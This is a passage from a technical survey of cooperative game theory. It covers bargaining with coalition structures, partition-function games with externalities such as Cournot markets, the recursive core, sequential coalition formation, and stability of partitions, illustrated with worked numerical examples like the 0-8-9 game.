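2. Allow transfers in these new units, so that each coalition's worth is the largest weighted sum it can reach.
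3. Compute the Shapley value of this TU game and convert the payoffs back to the original units.
4. If the players can attain these payoffs without transfers, they are a value of the NTU game. Otherwise, try different weights.

For the component {1, 2}, weights of 1 and 1 give a worth of 12, which the pair reaches at (12, 0). The Shapley value is (6, 6), but the pair cannot attain it because 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 exceeds the limit of 12. Weights of 1 and 2 also give a worth of 12. The Shapley value is then 6 each in weighted units, or (6, 3) in the original units, which the pair can attain, so the full outcome is (6, 3, 0). For a pair, this solution is the same as Nash's with fallback payoffs of 0. It ignores what either player could get with player 3.

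If the groups are a priori unions, all the players bargain over V(N). In the early 1990s, Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to this setting in *On non-transferable utility games with coalition structure*. Later authors proposed other extensions. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) compares five NTU values for games with unions: Winter's value, two that generalise the consistent value of Maschler and Owen, and two that apply Shapley's weighting method to TU values.

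All five agree in pure bargaining problems, where the players get fallback payoffs d unless everyone agrees. The common solution maximises the product of

(x_i − d_i)^(1/c_i)

over all players, where c_i is the number of members in player i's group. Each group therefore has the same total bargaining weight, which its members share equally.

The weights can be derived from the orders in which players arrive. In pure bargaining, a player adds something only by arriving last and completing the agreement. If the members of each group must arrive consecutively, each of the p groups has a 1/p chance of being last, and player i has a 1/c_i chance of being last among the c_i members of their group. Player i's expected share of the gains, in suitably weighted units, is therefore 1/(p·c_i), which is the condition for maximising the product.

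Suppose three players can attain any non-negative payoffs with x_1² + x_2² + x_3² ≤ 12 if they all agree, and get 0 otherwise. If they bargain separately, each gets 2. If players 1 and 2 form a union, the players' weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so their squared payoffs are 3, 3 and 6. Players 1 and 2 then get about 1.73 each, and player 3 gets about 2.45. Bargaining as a unit can therefore hurt its members even when utility is not transferable.

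Bergantiños and colleagues also derive the solution from efficiency and symmetry axioms similar to Owen's, together with two axioms from Nash. These require that the outcome stay the same when the units of utility change or when options the players would not have chosen are removed. The five values agree in pure bargaining, so the choice between them is unimportant there. This result is less helpful when smaller coalitions have real alternatives, because it assumes that they have none.

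### Bargaining under coalitional threats

Nash's solution measures each player's gain by subtracting that player's fallback payoff. When coalitions can also walk away, a modeller has to decide whether to subtract the payoffs they threaten to take as well. Vohra and Ray argue that coalitional threats should limit which agreements are possible, but should not be subtracted. Their solution takes the payoff vectors that no threat blocks and maximises the product of players' gains over their individual fallback payoffs, possibly with different weights for different players.

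They distinguish the payoff from failing to agree from an outside option that a player must leave the negotiations to use. We can treat what players 1 and 2 could get with player 3 as such an outside option, and set the payoff from failing to agree at 0. Player 2's option is worth 2. The table shows how their division changes as player 1's option improves:

| Player 1's outside option | Subtracting both options | Treating both as limits |
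|---|---|---|
| 4 | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| 5 | (6.5, 2.75) | (6, 3) |
| 6 | (7, 2.5) | (6, 3) |
| 7 | (7.5, 2.25) | (7, 2.5) |

In the last column, player 1's option has no effect unless it is worth more than the 6 he would get without it. This is the outside option principle, which Vohra and Ray extend from individuals to coalitions.

Most of Vohra and Ray's axioms are close to Nash's. The new one applies to two unblocked payoff vectors, x and y, when x is among the chosen outcomes. It requires that the players' payoffs in both vectors can be scaled up by the same factors so that x is still chosen while the threats stay the same. They construct a rule that subtracts an average of the coalitional threats and satisfies every axiom except this one. Their case against subtracting coalitional threats therefore depends on this axiom, which is harder to judge directly than the conclusion it supports.

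Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, had already proposed choosing the core allocation with the largest product of payoffs. That rule cannot be applied when the core is empty. Vohra and Ray avoid the problem in many games by requiring a coalition that breaks away to divide its payoff by the same solution that applies to everyone else. In the 0-8-9 game with equal weights, the members of a breakaway pair would have to take 4 each, so they block an allocation only if it gives both of them less than 4. The three players can therefore agree on (4, 4, 1), or the same payoffs in another order.

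More generally, Vohra and Ray prove that the all-player coalition can reach an efficient agreement in any TU game where it earns at least as much as any two disjoint coalitions earn separately, provided each player's bargaining weight is the same in every coalition. But this result rules out the offer that worried Aumann and Dreze's lunch guests, in which player 3 tempts player 1 with 5 out of 8.

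The restriction matters even when the core is non-empty. Suppose three players have 1 to share, players 1 and 2 could earn 0.8 without player 3, and no other smaller coalition earns anything. Compte and Jehiel's solution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Vohra and Ray's is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), because players 1 and 2 are committed to splitting the 0.8 equally, and whichever of them already gets 0.4 would gain nothing by leaving. Without that commitment, both could improve on (0.4, 0.3) by leaving and taking 0.45 and 0.35. Vohra and Ray's solution is therefore plausible only where players expect every new coalition to follow the same sharing norm.

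Without transfers, even this restriction may not produce an efficient agreement. In Vohra and Ray's full version of the three-player cycle, all three players can also work together and choose (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) or (2, 1, 3). Whichever they choose, some pair would do better by leaving. For example, players 2 and 3 would leave (3, 2, 1) to get 3 and 2. In Vohra and Ray's theory, any pair can survive with the third player alone, because players who break away cannot join someone outside their current coalition. If players 1 and 2 form the pair, the outcome is (3, 2, 0), although (3, 2, 1) would give player 3 more and the others the same.

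If the players could transfer payoffs, each pair would have 5 to share and all three would have 6. Two players who broke away would take 2.5 each, so the three players could agree on (2.5, 2.5, 1). The core would still be empty, because giving every pair at least 5 would require a total of at least 7.5.

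## When a coalition's worth depends on how the others are grouped

Writing v(S) as a single number assumes that S earns the same however the other players organise themselves. One can check this by keeping a coalition's members fixed, regrouping the outsiders, and working out what the coalition earns each time. The assumption holds for the municipalities, because municipality 1 pays 20 million for its own plant whether or not 2 and 3 build together. It would fail if municipality 1 lay downstream and a joint plant for 2 and 3 left the river cleaner than two small ones.

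If a coalition's earnings change when the other players regroup, the game has externalities between coalitions and needs a partition function, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963. It gives a worth v(S, B) to each coalition S in each partition B that contains S. This requires 10 worths for three players and 562,595 for ten, compared with 7 and 1,023 for a characteristic function.

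In Aumann and Dreze's games with a coalition structure, by contrast, the partition does not change what any coalition can earn. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, lists their paper with Thrall and Lucas's as an exception to the usual assumption that a coalition's worth does not depend on outsiders, but Aumann and Dreze's v depends only on the coalition's own members.

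Aumann and Dreze suggest a partition function for the law requiring at least four groups, but they do not develop the idea. Their method needs a single value v(S) for each coalition S, whether S forms or is only a threat. With externalities, component efficiency still makes sense, because each component Bk of the partition B can divide v(Bk, B). But carrying out a threat to form S would create a new partition, so the value of S would depend on how the other players then grouped themselves.

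### Three firms in one market

Suppose three identical firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce, as in Antoine Cournot's model of competition. The price falls by 1 for each extra unit on the market, and the highest price any buyer would pay is 12 above the cost of producing a unit. Firms that merge act as one seller.

If the other sellers produce Q in total, a seller that produces q earns q(12 − Q − q), which is largest at q = (12 − Q)/2. With k sellers, each therefore produces 12/(k + 1) and earns 144/(k + 1)².

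| Partition | Earnings of each seller | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 9 | 27 |
| A merged pair and a single firm | 16 | 32 |
| A monopoly of all three | 36 | 36 |

When two firms merge, their joint earnings fall from 18 to 16, while the outsider's earnings rise from 9 to 16. The merged firm produces less than the two did separately, which raises the price, and the outsider responds by producing more.

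If three firms form a monopoly and share its profit equally, each gets 12. A firm that leaves gets 16 if the other two stay together, but only 9 if they split up. Whether the monopoly is stable therefore depends on what a firm expects the others to do if it leaves.

### Assumptions about the remaining players

| What the leaving firm expects | Its payoff | Is an equal split of the monopoly profit stable? |
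|---|---|---|
| The others flood the market | 0 | Yes |
| The others choose the partition that is worst for it | 9 | Yes |
| The others break up | 9 | Yes |
| The others stay together | 16 | No |
| The others choose the partition that is best for it | 16 | No |
| The others respond in their own interest | 9 | Yes |

Only a single firm could gain by leaving, since two firms already get 24 between them and could earn at most 18 if they left. If a single firm can get 16 by leaving, no other way of dividing the total would keep all three firms together either, because they would need 48.

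The first assumption corresponds to Aumann's α definition, under which a coalition counts only on what it can guarantee. The other two firms could drive the price down to cost, so the theory predicts that a firm would accept any share of the monopoly profit, however small. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, call this prediction "clearly absurd". Driving the price that low would also eliminate the other two firms' profits, so they have no reason to do it.

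Hart and Kurz, who rate partitions by their Owen values, proposed two rules for groups that lose members. The remaining members split into single players under the gamma rule and stay together under the delta rule. Both rules leave all other groups unchanged. Abe and Funaki (2018), in *The Projective Core of Symmetric Games with Externalities*, treat the delta rule as no reaction, because it describes the situation just after a coalition has left.

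For example, suppose five firms in the same market form the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Each group earns 16, so firm 1's equal share is 5.33. If firm 1 leaves, its payoff depends on the rule:

| Rule | New partition | Firm 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All the others break up | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 4 |
| Gamma | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5} | 5.76 |
| Delta | {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} | 9 |
| All the others merge | {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 16 |

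Leaving hurts firm 1 only if all the others break up. The gamma rule is plausible if a group's contract requires every member's participation, and the delta rule if the contract survives a departure. The modeller can sometimes check which case applies by reading the contract.

When some firms leave a monopoly of all the firms, those left behind become separate sellers under the gamma rule. An equal split of the profit is then stable for any number of firms. Under the delta rule, the equal split is unstable whenever there are three or more firms. No partition other than the monopoly is stable under the delta rule either, because it would earn less than the monopoly and all the firms could gain by merging. This agrees with Abe and Funaki's finding that the core under this rule is empty for every partition of a Cournot market, although two firms are an exception.

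### When the choice of rule does not matter

A modeller can first try the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions about how outsiders will regroup. If a division is stable when players who leave expect the partition that is best for them, it is stable under the other rules too. If it is unstable even when they expect the worst partition, it is unstable under every rule.

In one of Abe and Funaki's examples, five firms compete on price, as in Joseph Bertrand's model. A group of s firms has a unit cost of 6 − s, and buyers demand 12 − p units at price p. The largest group takes the whole market by charging no more than the next-largest group's cost. A monopoly of all five firms earns 30.25, or 6.05 per firm.

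If four firms leave, the fifth has a unit cost of 5. The four charge 5, sell 7 units at a margin of 3 and earn 21, or 5.25 each. Smaller groups do worse, even if everyone else splits up: three firms get at most 4.67 each, two get 3.50 each, and one firm gets nothing. An equal split of the monopoly profit is therefore stable however the others regroup. But in the Cournot market, a small firm can benefit when its rivals merge, so the choice of rule matters.

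### Predicting the response

The other approach is to work out how the remaining players would choose to group themselves. After one firm leaves the three-firm monopoly, the other two can earn 16 together or 9 each separately. However they divide the 16, one of them gets 8 or less and would do better alone. They therefore split up, and the first firm earns 9. A monopoly is stable if it gives every firm at least 9.

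The recursive core applies this reasoning to games of any size. Kóczy (2009), in *Stationary Consistent Equilibrium Coalition Structures Constitute the Recursive Core*, defines it as follows:

1. For a single player, the core contains the only possible outcome.
2. If some players leave and form their own coalitions, the remaining players face a smaller partition function game, called the residual game. Solve it in the same way.
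3. If the residual game has a non-empty core, the leavers expect one of its outcomes. If its core is empty, they consider every outcome possible.
4. The leavers block the original outcome only if they can gain under every response they consider possible. The recursive core contains the outcomes that nobody blocks.

Step 4 is cautious, and even this version can leave no stable outcome (Kóczy also discusses an optimistic one). Suppose the market has five firms, and firm 1 leaves a monopoly that pays each firm 7.2. The other four would get 4 each as a single group or as four separate sellers, but 4.5 each as two pairs. Neither pair would then break up, because if one firm left its partner, the other pair would split too and every firm would get 4. Firm 1 can therefore expect to be one of three sellers and earn 9. The monopoly earns 36 in total, so it cannot give all five firms 9. Every other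 partition earns less than 36, so all five firms could gain by merging. No partition is stable, and the recursive core of this game is therefore empty.

### Forming coalitions one at a time

Bloch models coalition formation as a sequence of proposals, which avoids separate assumptions about outsiders. A player proposes a coalition, and if all its members accept, they leave the game for good. Anyone who rejects a proposal makes the next one. A fixed rule divides the payoffs in Bloch's model, while the players in Ray and Vohra's 1999 model also negotiate the division.

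Both models predict one large cartel and a few single firms in a Cournot market. To see why, suppose L firms have already left and m firms remain. Together, the remaining firms would get 144/(m(L + 2)²) each. If they all split up, each would get 144/(m + L + 1)². Staying together is at least as good if

(m + L + 1)² ≥ m(L + 2)², which simplifies to (m − 1)(m − (L + 1)²) ≥ 0.

A group of two or more therefore holds together only if m is at least (L + 1)², which means at least four remaining firms after one departure and at least nine after two.

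With four firms or fewer, any firm that leaves causes the rest to split up, so the full cartel survives. With five, one firm can leave and rely on the other four to stay together. It then earns 16, while each cartel member earns 4. With ten, one firm can leave safely, but if a second left, the remaining cartel of eight would collapse. Ray and Vohra prove that these are the only possible cartel sizes in their model if the players are patient enough.

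In the five-firm market, the four cartel members would do better as two pairs. But if coalitions form one at a time, the first pair cannot rely on the other two members to merge, because those two would get 5.76 each if they stayed separate and only 4.5 each if they merged. Kóczy's model yields a different result because it lets a group commit to both pairs at once.

### Why agreements can be inefficient

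*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) shows that when there are externalities, negotiators can reach an inefficient outcome even if they can sign any binding contract and know all the relevant facts. In the paper's model, a group can split but not merge again, and players who leave predict where the splitting will stop.

One example is a public good that everyone can use. Producing a quantity y costs y and gives each player a benefit of √y. A coalition of s players gains the most by producing s²/4. Each member then gains s/4 after paying an equal share of the cost, and each outsider gains s/2 for free.

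With three players, full cooperation gives 0.75 each. If one leaves, the other two keep producing and get 0.5 each, while the free rider gets 1. The three-player agreement therefore breaks down, even though it yields 2.25 in total and the new outcome yields only 2. With four players, full cooperation gives 1 each. If one leaves, a second player then leaves too, and the process stops with two producers and two free riders. The first player to leave still gets 1, and so gains nothing by leaving. Full cooperation is stable in this model only if the number of players is a power of 2.

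In this example, cooperation survives when a departure would cause a long chain of further departures. The Cournot market shows a similar pattern. Ray and Vohra find that, in markets of up to nine firms, the outcome must be inefficient with five to eight firms, but an efficient agreement exists for all other sizes. For nine firms, however, their later bargaining model predicts a cartel of eight and one outsider, so the prediction depends on how coalitions can form as well as on their worths.

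The result also depends on whether players can renegotiate. The two producers could offer the free rider slightly more than 1 to return, and all three would gain. But once the free rider returns, another player could threaten to leave, so the free rider may lose its advantage. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, cites work by Gomes and by Hyndman and Ray showing that renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome if it costs nothing.

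### Existence and the order of bargaining

Some of these games have no stable solution. Hart and Kurz found a game in which every partition is unstable even under the α assumption, which makes it hardest for a coalition to justify leaving. When players' preferred partners form a cycle, as in the three-player hedonic game, Bloch's model has no equilibrium in which players' choices depend only on the coalitions already formed and the current offer. Ray and Vohra prove that such an equilibrium always exists if players can negotiate how to divide each coalition's worth, although a proposer may have to choose randomly among coalitions.

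Montero instead has each new proposer chosen at random, including after a rejection. Players reach agreement without delay if merging any set of coalitions never lowers the total payoff of those still in the game. The three-firm Cournot market fails this condition because two firms that merge jointly lose 2. Even when the condition holds, the partition may be inefficient. Random selection tends to favour the proposer, whereas letting the first player to reject an offer make the next one tends to favour responders.

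Montero also gives an example in which superadditivity no longer makes the all-player coalition the best choice. Three players get 3 each if they stay separate. If two of them form a pair, the pair gets 7 and the third player gets nothing. All three together get 8. Every merger of two coalitions raises their joint payoff, first from 6 to 7 and then from 7 to 8, but the three players' total is highest, at 9, when they all stay separate.

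## Comparing outcomes across partitions

Comparing partitions requires assumptions about how each group would share its worth and what the other players would do. In Maschler's 0-8-9 game, players 1 and 2 get 4 each as a pair and 3 each if player 3 joins them, so a pair seems likely to form. Methods that make different assumptions reach different conclusions, even in this small game.

### Obstacles to a comparison

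A solution for a partition B assumes that B has already formed, so it does not predict who will cooperate. Polanski and Vega-Redondo, in *Coalition bargaining in repeated games*, make the same point about the core, the Shapley value and the bargaining set.

Many solutions also give a player a range of payoffs instead of a single figure. Shenoy discusses an example from 1962 with two chemical companies and two manufacturers. According to the bargaining set, the first chemical company gets between 115 and 225 if it teams up with one manufacturer, and between 90 and 225 with the other. The company cannot tell from these ranges which partner is better.

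Without transferable utility, we cannot use total payoff to choose between partitions when players disagree. In the example with two pianists and two singers, both pianists prefer one partition and both singers prefer the other.

A player who changes groups must also guess what the others will do. Their choices can matter even if v(S) doesn't depend on outsiders, because the payoff rule may depend on how outsiders are grouped. Under the Owen value, player 3 in the 0-8-9 game gets 3 if players 1 and 2 bargain separately, but only 0.5 if they bargain as a unit.

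The last difficulty arises when the partition exists for reasons outside v. The two professors who agreed to ignore their attachment to home get 80 each there and could earn 100 each abroad. The first would stay for as little as 70 and the second for as little as 30, so living at home is worth 30 to the first and 70 to the second. Including this, staying is worth 110 to the first and 150 to the second, so both prefer to stay, even though the payoffs alone favour leaving. A modeller who wants to compare the two partitions has to include the considerations that the professors left out of the bargaining, and these may be impossible to measure.

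### Fixing the payoffs in advance

One way to get a single figure for each player is to choose a payoff rule and apply it to every partition. Shenoy's method then works as follows:

1. Compute every player's payoff under each partition.
2. Say that partition P dominates partition Q if some component of P gives all its members more than they get under Q.
3. Keep the partitions that no other partition dominates.

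With the Aumann-Dreze value, any pair in the 0-8-9 game splits its 8 equally, so player 1 gets 4 with either partner and gains nothing by switching from player 2 to player 3. The partition {1, 2}, {3} is therefore stable, as are the other two partitions with a pair. All three dominate {1, 2, 3}, which gives everyone 3. By a theorem of Shenoy's, the all-player coalition would be stable here only if it were worth at least 12, enough to give everyone 4. The bargaining set leads to the same three partitions.

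The method can also leave no stable partition. Consider again the voting game in which players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each, player 4 has two, and three votes win a prize of 1. Under the Aumann-Dreze value, the players can go round in a circle:

- Players 4 and 1 form a pair and get 1/2 each.
- Player 4 leaves to join players 2 and 3. She gets 2/3 and they get 1/6 each, so all three gain.
- Players 2 and 3 leave her for player 1. Each of the three gets 1/3, so all three gain again.
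- Player 1 returns to player 4, and both get 1/2.

Player 4 earns more with two partners than with one, although one partner is enough to win. Shenoy calls this the paradox of smaller coalitions and attributes it to the Aumann-Dreze value, which does not depend on the players outside the component. He proposes dividing the prize in proportion to the members' Shapley values in the full game. The chi-value, which adds the same amount to each member's Shapley value, gives a third division.

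| Payoff rule | Player 4 with one partner | Player 4 with two partners | Players 1, 2 and 3 | Stable winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Dreze value | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3 each | none |
| Proportional to Shapley values | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1/3 each | {1, 2, 3} |
| Chi-value | 2/3, 1/3 | 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | 1/3 each | {1, 2, 3}, or player 4 with one partner |

The prediction for this game therefore depends entirely on how the modeller expects the winners to share.

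Hart and Kurz used the Owen value as the payoff rule in 1983 and applied their theory to particular games the following year. In their model, each player names the coalition they want to join. A partition is stable if no group of players can all gain by naming different coalitions, when the groups they leave react by the gamma or the delta rule. Hart and Kurz also defined alpha and beta tests, which are more cautious. Any partition that is stable under the gamma or delta rule also passes both of these tests. Abe restates all four tests as direct conditions on partitions, so a modeller can check them without constructing the naming game.

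In the 0-8-9 game, the Owen value gives 4.25 to each member of a pair, and 3 to each player if all three bargain together or separately. The pairs are therefore stable under all four tests. But these pairs are bargaining alliances whose members still share 9 with the third player, so Hart and Kurz's method does not predict that anyone will be left out of the final deal.

### Rules that guarantee a stable partition

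Some payoff rules never lead to a cycle. Casajus proved that every TU game has a stable partition under the chi-value, and Casajus and Kohl show how to find one:

1. For each coalition K, compute the correction Δ(K) = [v(K) − Sh(K)]/|K|, where Sh(K) is the total Shapley value of its members in the full game.
2. Form the coalition with the largest correction.
3. Remove its members and repeat with the remaining players.

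In the 0-8-9 game, every player has a Shapley value of 3. The correction is (8 − 6)/2 = 1 for a pair, 0 for all three players and −3 for a single player. A pair forms first, and its members get 3 + 1 = 4 each.

To see why the procedure works, suppose a group C wants to break away from the resulting partition. When the first coalition containing a member of C formed, all of C was still available, so C's correction cannot be larger than that coalition's. That member therefore gains nothing by joining C. A stable partition also gives each player i at least v(i), since otherwise i would leave. This means null players do not receive negative payoffs, provided players are free to choose their partners.

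The proof works because two players who belong to the same two coalitions always agree on which is better. Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, calls such preferences pairwise-aligned. He shows that, if preferences can vary enough, a stable partition exists in every case if and only if preferences are always pairwise-aligned. Nash bargaining over each coalition's output meets this condition, but the Aumann-Dreze value does not. In the voting game, player 4 wants player 2 in her coalition with player 1, while player 1 prefers to keep player 2 out.

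This also helps explain why Casajus's guarantee is compatible with the cycles that can occur in hedonic games, where preferences need not be aligned. *On the stability of coalition structures* (Casajus, 2008) resolves an apparent conflict between the guarantee and an impossibility result for those games. Casajus and La Mura later proved a similar guarantee for their own value in all monotonic games. For the Aumann-Dreze value, researchers have to look for conditions on the game instead, as *Coalition Formation and Stability* does. For example, if the game is convex, no player's payoff falls when their component grows, so the all-player coalition is stable.

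A stable partition can waste much of what the players could earn. In another of Shenoy's examples, v(12) = v(13) = 50, v(23) = 56 and v(123) = 80. The Shapley value for all three players is about (24.67, 27.67, 27.67). Players 2 and 3 would get 28 each as a pair, so they leave player 1. They each gain a third of a unit, player 1 loses everything, and the total falls from 80 to 56. The chi-value leads to the same result.

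The core for the all-player coalition is not empty in this game, so the three players could have agreed on a division that kept them together, such as the nucleolus of (22.67, 28.67, 28.67). In their 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues first find a stable partition, then compute the Shapley value and the nucleolus of each component. The nucleolus always preserves stability within the component, but the Shapley value is certain to do so only if the component's game is convex.

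### Letting payoffs adjust to offers

A modeller could also let the payoffs in each coalition depend on what its members could get elsewhere, instead of imposing a rule. Karos (2015), in *Stable partitions for games with non-transferable utilities and externalities*, starts with a list of payoffs for every player in every partition. Players repeatedly use this list to make claims on one another and renegotiate. Karos proves that every game in his model has a list that renegotiation leaves unchanged and that leads to a stable partition. The list is also efficient and individually rational, and treats identical players alike. In the 0-8-9 game, these properties already require an equal split in every coalition, so a pair is stable again.

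Karos motivates the model with the 2014 bidding for Alstom, a French power and rail company. General Electric made a binding offer in early May, although Siemens had announced its interest in late April. Siemens and Mitsubishi made a joint offer on June 16, and General Electric revised its own three days later. Karos concludes that players respond to actual offers, and that the mere possibility of a rival deal has little effect. The timing fits this view, but we don't know how much General Electric would have offered in May if Siemens had not announced its interest.

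His theorem proves that suitable payoffs exist for each game. It doesn't show that players would settle on them.

### Comparing whole outcomes by blocking

If players can negotiate their shares as freely as they choose their partners, the analyst compares outcomes that each consist of a partition of the players and a division of the payoffs. The analyst keeps only the outcomes that no coalition can block.

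No outcome passes this test in the 0-8-9 game, because its core is empty for every partition. The outcome (4, 4, 0) with {1, 2}, {3} was stable under the Aumann-Dreze value, but it fails here because players 1 and 3, who have 4 between them, could form a pair and take 5 and 3. Shenoy gives a similar example in which each pair earns 2 and all three players together earn 2.5.

Under the Aumann-Dreze value, player 3 cannot make this offer. Every pair must split equally, so he can offer player 1 only the 4 that player 1 already has. The partition is stable because an excluded player cannot accept a smaller share to get into a coalition. When a partition is stable under a fixed rule, players have no reason to change partners while the rule holds, but they may still gain by agreeing on different shares. This kind of stability is convincing if a law, a contract or a strong norm would also fix the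 shares in any new coalition. Otherwise, players 1 and 3 can gain 4 units between them by ignoring the rule.

The result also depends on whether the modeller compares outcomes or partitions. In one version of Shenoy's model, players may divide each component's worth in any individually rational way, but one partition dominates another only if one of its components can improve on every division available under the other. In the 0-8-9 game, the all-player coalition can improve on any division of 8 by giving everyone an extra 1/3. A pair cannot improve on every division of 9, because its members may already have 4.5 each. Therefore {1, 2, 3} is the only stable partition in this version. But players 1 and 3 could block (4.5, 4.5, 0), the division that stops players 1 and 2 from improving.

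When every outcome can be blocked by some coalition, we can still study where repeated blocking leads. Herings and Kóczy (2020), in *The Equivalence of the Minimal Dominant Set and the Myopic Stable Set*, study the smallest set of outcomes that players can always reach by blocking moves and can never leave. This minimal dominant set always exists and is unique. If some partition has a non-empty core, the set equals the coalition structure core. In a three-player majority game where any coalition of two or three players earns 1, the set contains every division of the 1 between two players and no outcome in which all three form a coalition.

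In the 0-8-9 game, the set contains every division of 8 by a pair and every division of 9 in which somebody gets at most 1. A pair can take in the third player only if it gives him at most the extra unit he brings, and another pair can then break up the agreement. The equal split (3, 3, 3) is not in the set because the players would never return to it after leaving. Even with such outcomes excluded, a player could end up with anything from 0 to 9.

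### Bargaining sets that choose the partition

Aumann and Maschler's bargaining set is non-empty for every partition with a non-empty feasible set, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Mas-Colell's version, in which a coalition objects to the whole proposal, can rule out some partitions. Zhou refined this version in 1994 by requiring more of a counter-objection. As Shimomura describes it, the countering coalition must include some but not all of the objectors and at least one outsider, so it has to draw members away from the objecting coalition.

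To apply Zhou's test:

1. Take a partition and a division of its components' worths.
2. Find every coalition that could give all its members more.
3. For each way it could do so, look for an overlapping coalition that can match its promises to the members they share and give everyone else at least what they have now.
4. Keep the outcome if every objection has such an answer.

Suppose players 1 and 2 in the 0-8-9 game have formed a pair and taken 4 each. The three players can object by forming the all-player coalition and taking an extra 1/3 each. Zhou's condition requires any answering coalition to include someone outside the objecting one, so no answer is possible here. The same objection rules out any other division by a pair. Under Mas-Colell's definition, players 1 and 3 could answer the objection to (4, 4, 0) by forming a pair, and that division would survive.

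The equal split (3, 3, 3) passes Zhou's test. If players 1 and 2 object, each must get more than 3, so neither can get 5. Player 3 can then form a pair with either of them, match what that player was promised and still keep 3. Any other division of the 9 in which nobody gets more than 4 also passes, as do some in which two players get the same amount above 4, such as (4.25, 4.25, 0.5).

Shimomura's steady bargaining set is smaller because a single coalition must be able to answer every objection that a given group could make. In this game, the two largest shares must then be equal. For example, (4, 4, 1) is in the set but (4, 3, 2) is not. In TU games, both Zhou's set and the steady set are non-empty for every partition with the largest total. Without transferable utility, they can be empty for all partitions.

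These sets avoid a fixed sharing rule, but they select the all-player coalition here because they allow no response to its objection. This conflicts with the reasoning in Maschler's lunch example, where the other two players avoid inviting player 3 because he could then tempt one of them away. Zhou's condition excludes this response when all three players object together.

### Forming coalitions in stages

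A modeller can represent the lunch guests' worry directly by specifying who moves when and letting the players look ahead. Aumann and Myerson did this in 1988 for players who form links with one another. Two players form a link if both agree, and links are permanent. A coalition can earn its worth only if its members are connected, and everyone receives the Shapley value of the resulting game. The 0-8-9 game gives these payoffs:

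| Links | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | 5⅔ | 1⅔ | 1⅔ |
| All three pairs | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Once players 1 and 2 have a link, player 1 could raise his payoff from 4 to 5⅔ by also linking with player 3. But players 2 and 3 would then link with each other to raise their payoffs from 1⅔ to 3. Player 1 would end up with 3, so he refuses to link with player 3, and player 2 refuses for the same reason. The pair lasts because both members foresee this response. If they considered only their immediate gain, all three would end up connected.

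Aumann and Myerson still use a fixed payoff rule. In bargaining models, the players also negotiate the shares. Suppose a player proposes a coalition and a division, anyone who rejects it makes the next proposal, and a payoff received one round later is worth only δ times as much. Let x be the payoff a proposer can expect. A responder accepts δx. A proposer who forms a pair keeps 8 − δx, so x = 8/(1 + δ), which is close to 4 if the players are patient. Including the third player would add 1 to the coalition's worth, but the proposer would have to give away another δx. A pair is better for the proposer whenever δ is above 1/7, so even quite impatient players leave one player out.

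Ray and Vohra place such models and the blocking approach in one framework. At each date, a protocol selects a coalition that may change the current state, possibly with the consent of other players. The movers compare their expected payoffs over the whole future. In equilibrium, nobody who takes part would do better by keeping the current state or refusing, and the selected coalition has no other acceptable move that all its members prefer. The framework covers the blocking approach, where coalitions move without anyone else's consent, and the bargaining approach, where a single player proposes and the others respond.

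The drawback is that the result can depend on the protocol. Polanski and Vega-Redondo note that well-known bargaining models lead to the Shapley value, the nucleolus or a point in the core, depending on their details. They replace the protocol with three conditions for players who meet repeatedly:

1. A coalition forms with positive probability if and only if every member gets at least the share he or she expects.
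2. Each coalition divides everything it earns.
3. Its members gain equally relative to their expectations.

In the 0-8-9 game, suppose the interaction almost never ends and each acceptable coalition keeps a real chance of forming. Each player then expects 4. A pair earns 8, just enough to meet these expectations, but all three players together would need 12 and earn only 9. So pairs keep forming and the all-player coalition never does. This result agrees with the bargaining model, except that players can now change partners from one date to the next.

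### Recent work on joining under a given rule

In most of these models, a coalition can refuse a new member. *Coalitions on the Fly in Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studies players who arrive one at a time and either join an existing coalition or start a new one. Newcomers know the sharing rule but not who will arrive later, so they choose the option with the highest immediate payoff.

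This can reverse the result for the 0-8-9 game. Suppose the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and every coalition shares equally. Player 2 joins player 1, and they get 4 each. Player 3 would get 3 by joining them and 0 by staying alone, so he joins, and everyone ends up with 3. Under the Aumann-Dreze value, the outcome is therefore a pair if its members can keep player 3 out, and the all-player coalition if they cannot.

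Zhang and colleagues look for rules that lead such players to a high total. They focus on rules that never reduce a share a player has already received, in games where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. If the largest worth of any coalition is at least three times the smallest, no such rule can guarantee more than 3 × smallest/largest of the best possible total. They construct a rule that guarantees this fraction or one half, whichever is lower. If the largest worth is 12 times the smallest, for example, their rule guarantees one quarter of the best possible total, and no such rule can guarantee more. The result gives no guarantee for the 0-8-9 game, because a player alone has worth 0.

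Persuading people to join can also make a coalition less stable afterwards. In *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026), a payment process compensates players for their position in the coalition's formation. In one example, the resulting allocation puts a weight of 3/4 on the Shapley value and 1/4 on equal division, but only the pure Shapley value would be in the core. If two players earn 1 together and a third adds nothing, this mixture gives the productive players 11/24 each and the third player 1/12. The productive pair then gets 11/12 in total but could earn 1 by leaving.

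### Which coalitions people form

In the three-player experiment by Funaki, Sol and Willinger, most groups formed a pair, which supports the prediction of an exclusive pair. But the Aumann-Dreze value, the chi-value and the bargaining set all predict an equal split within a symmetric pair, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

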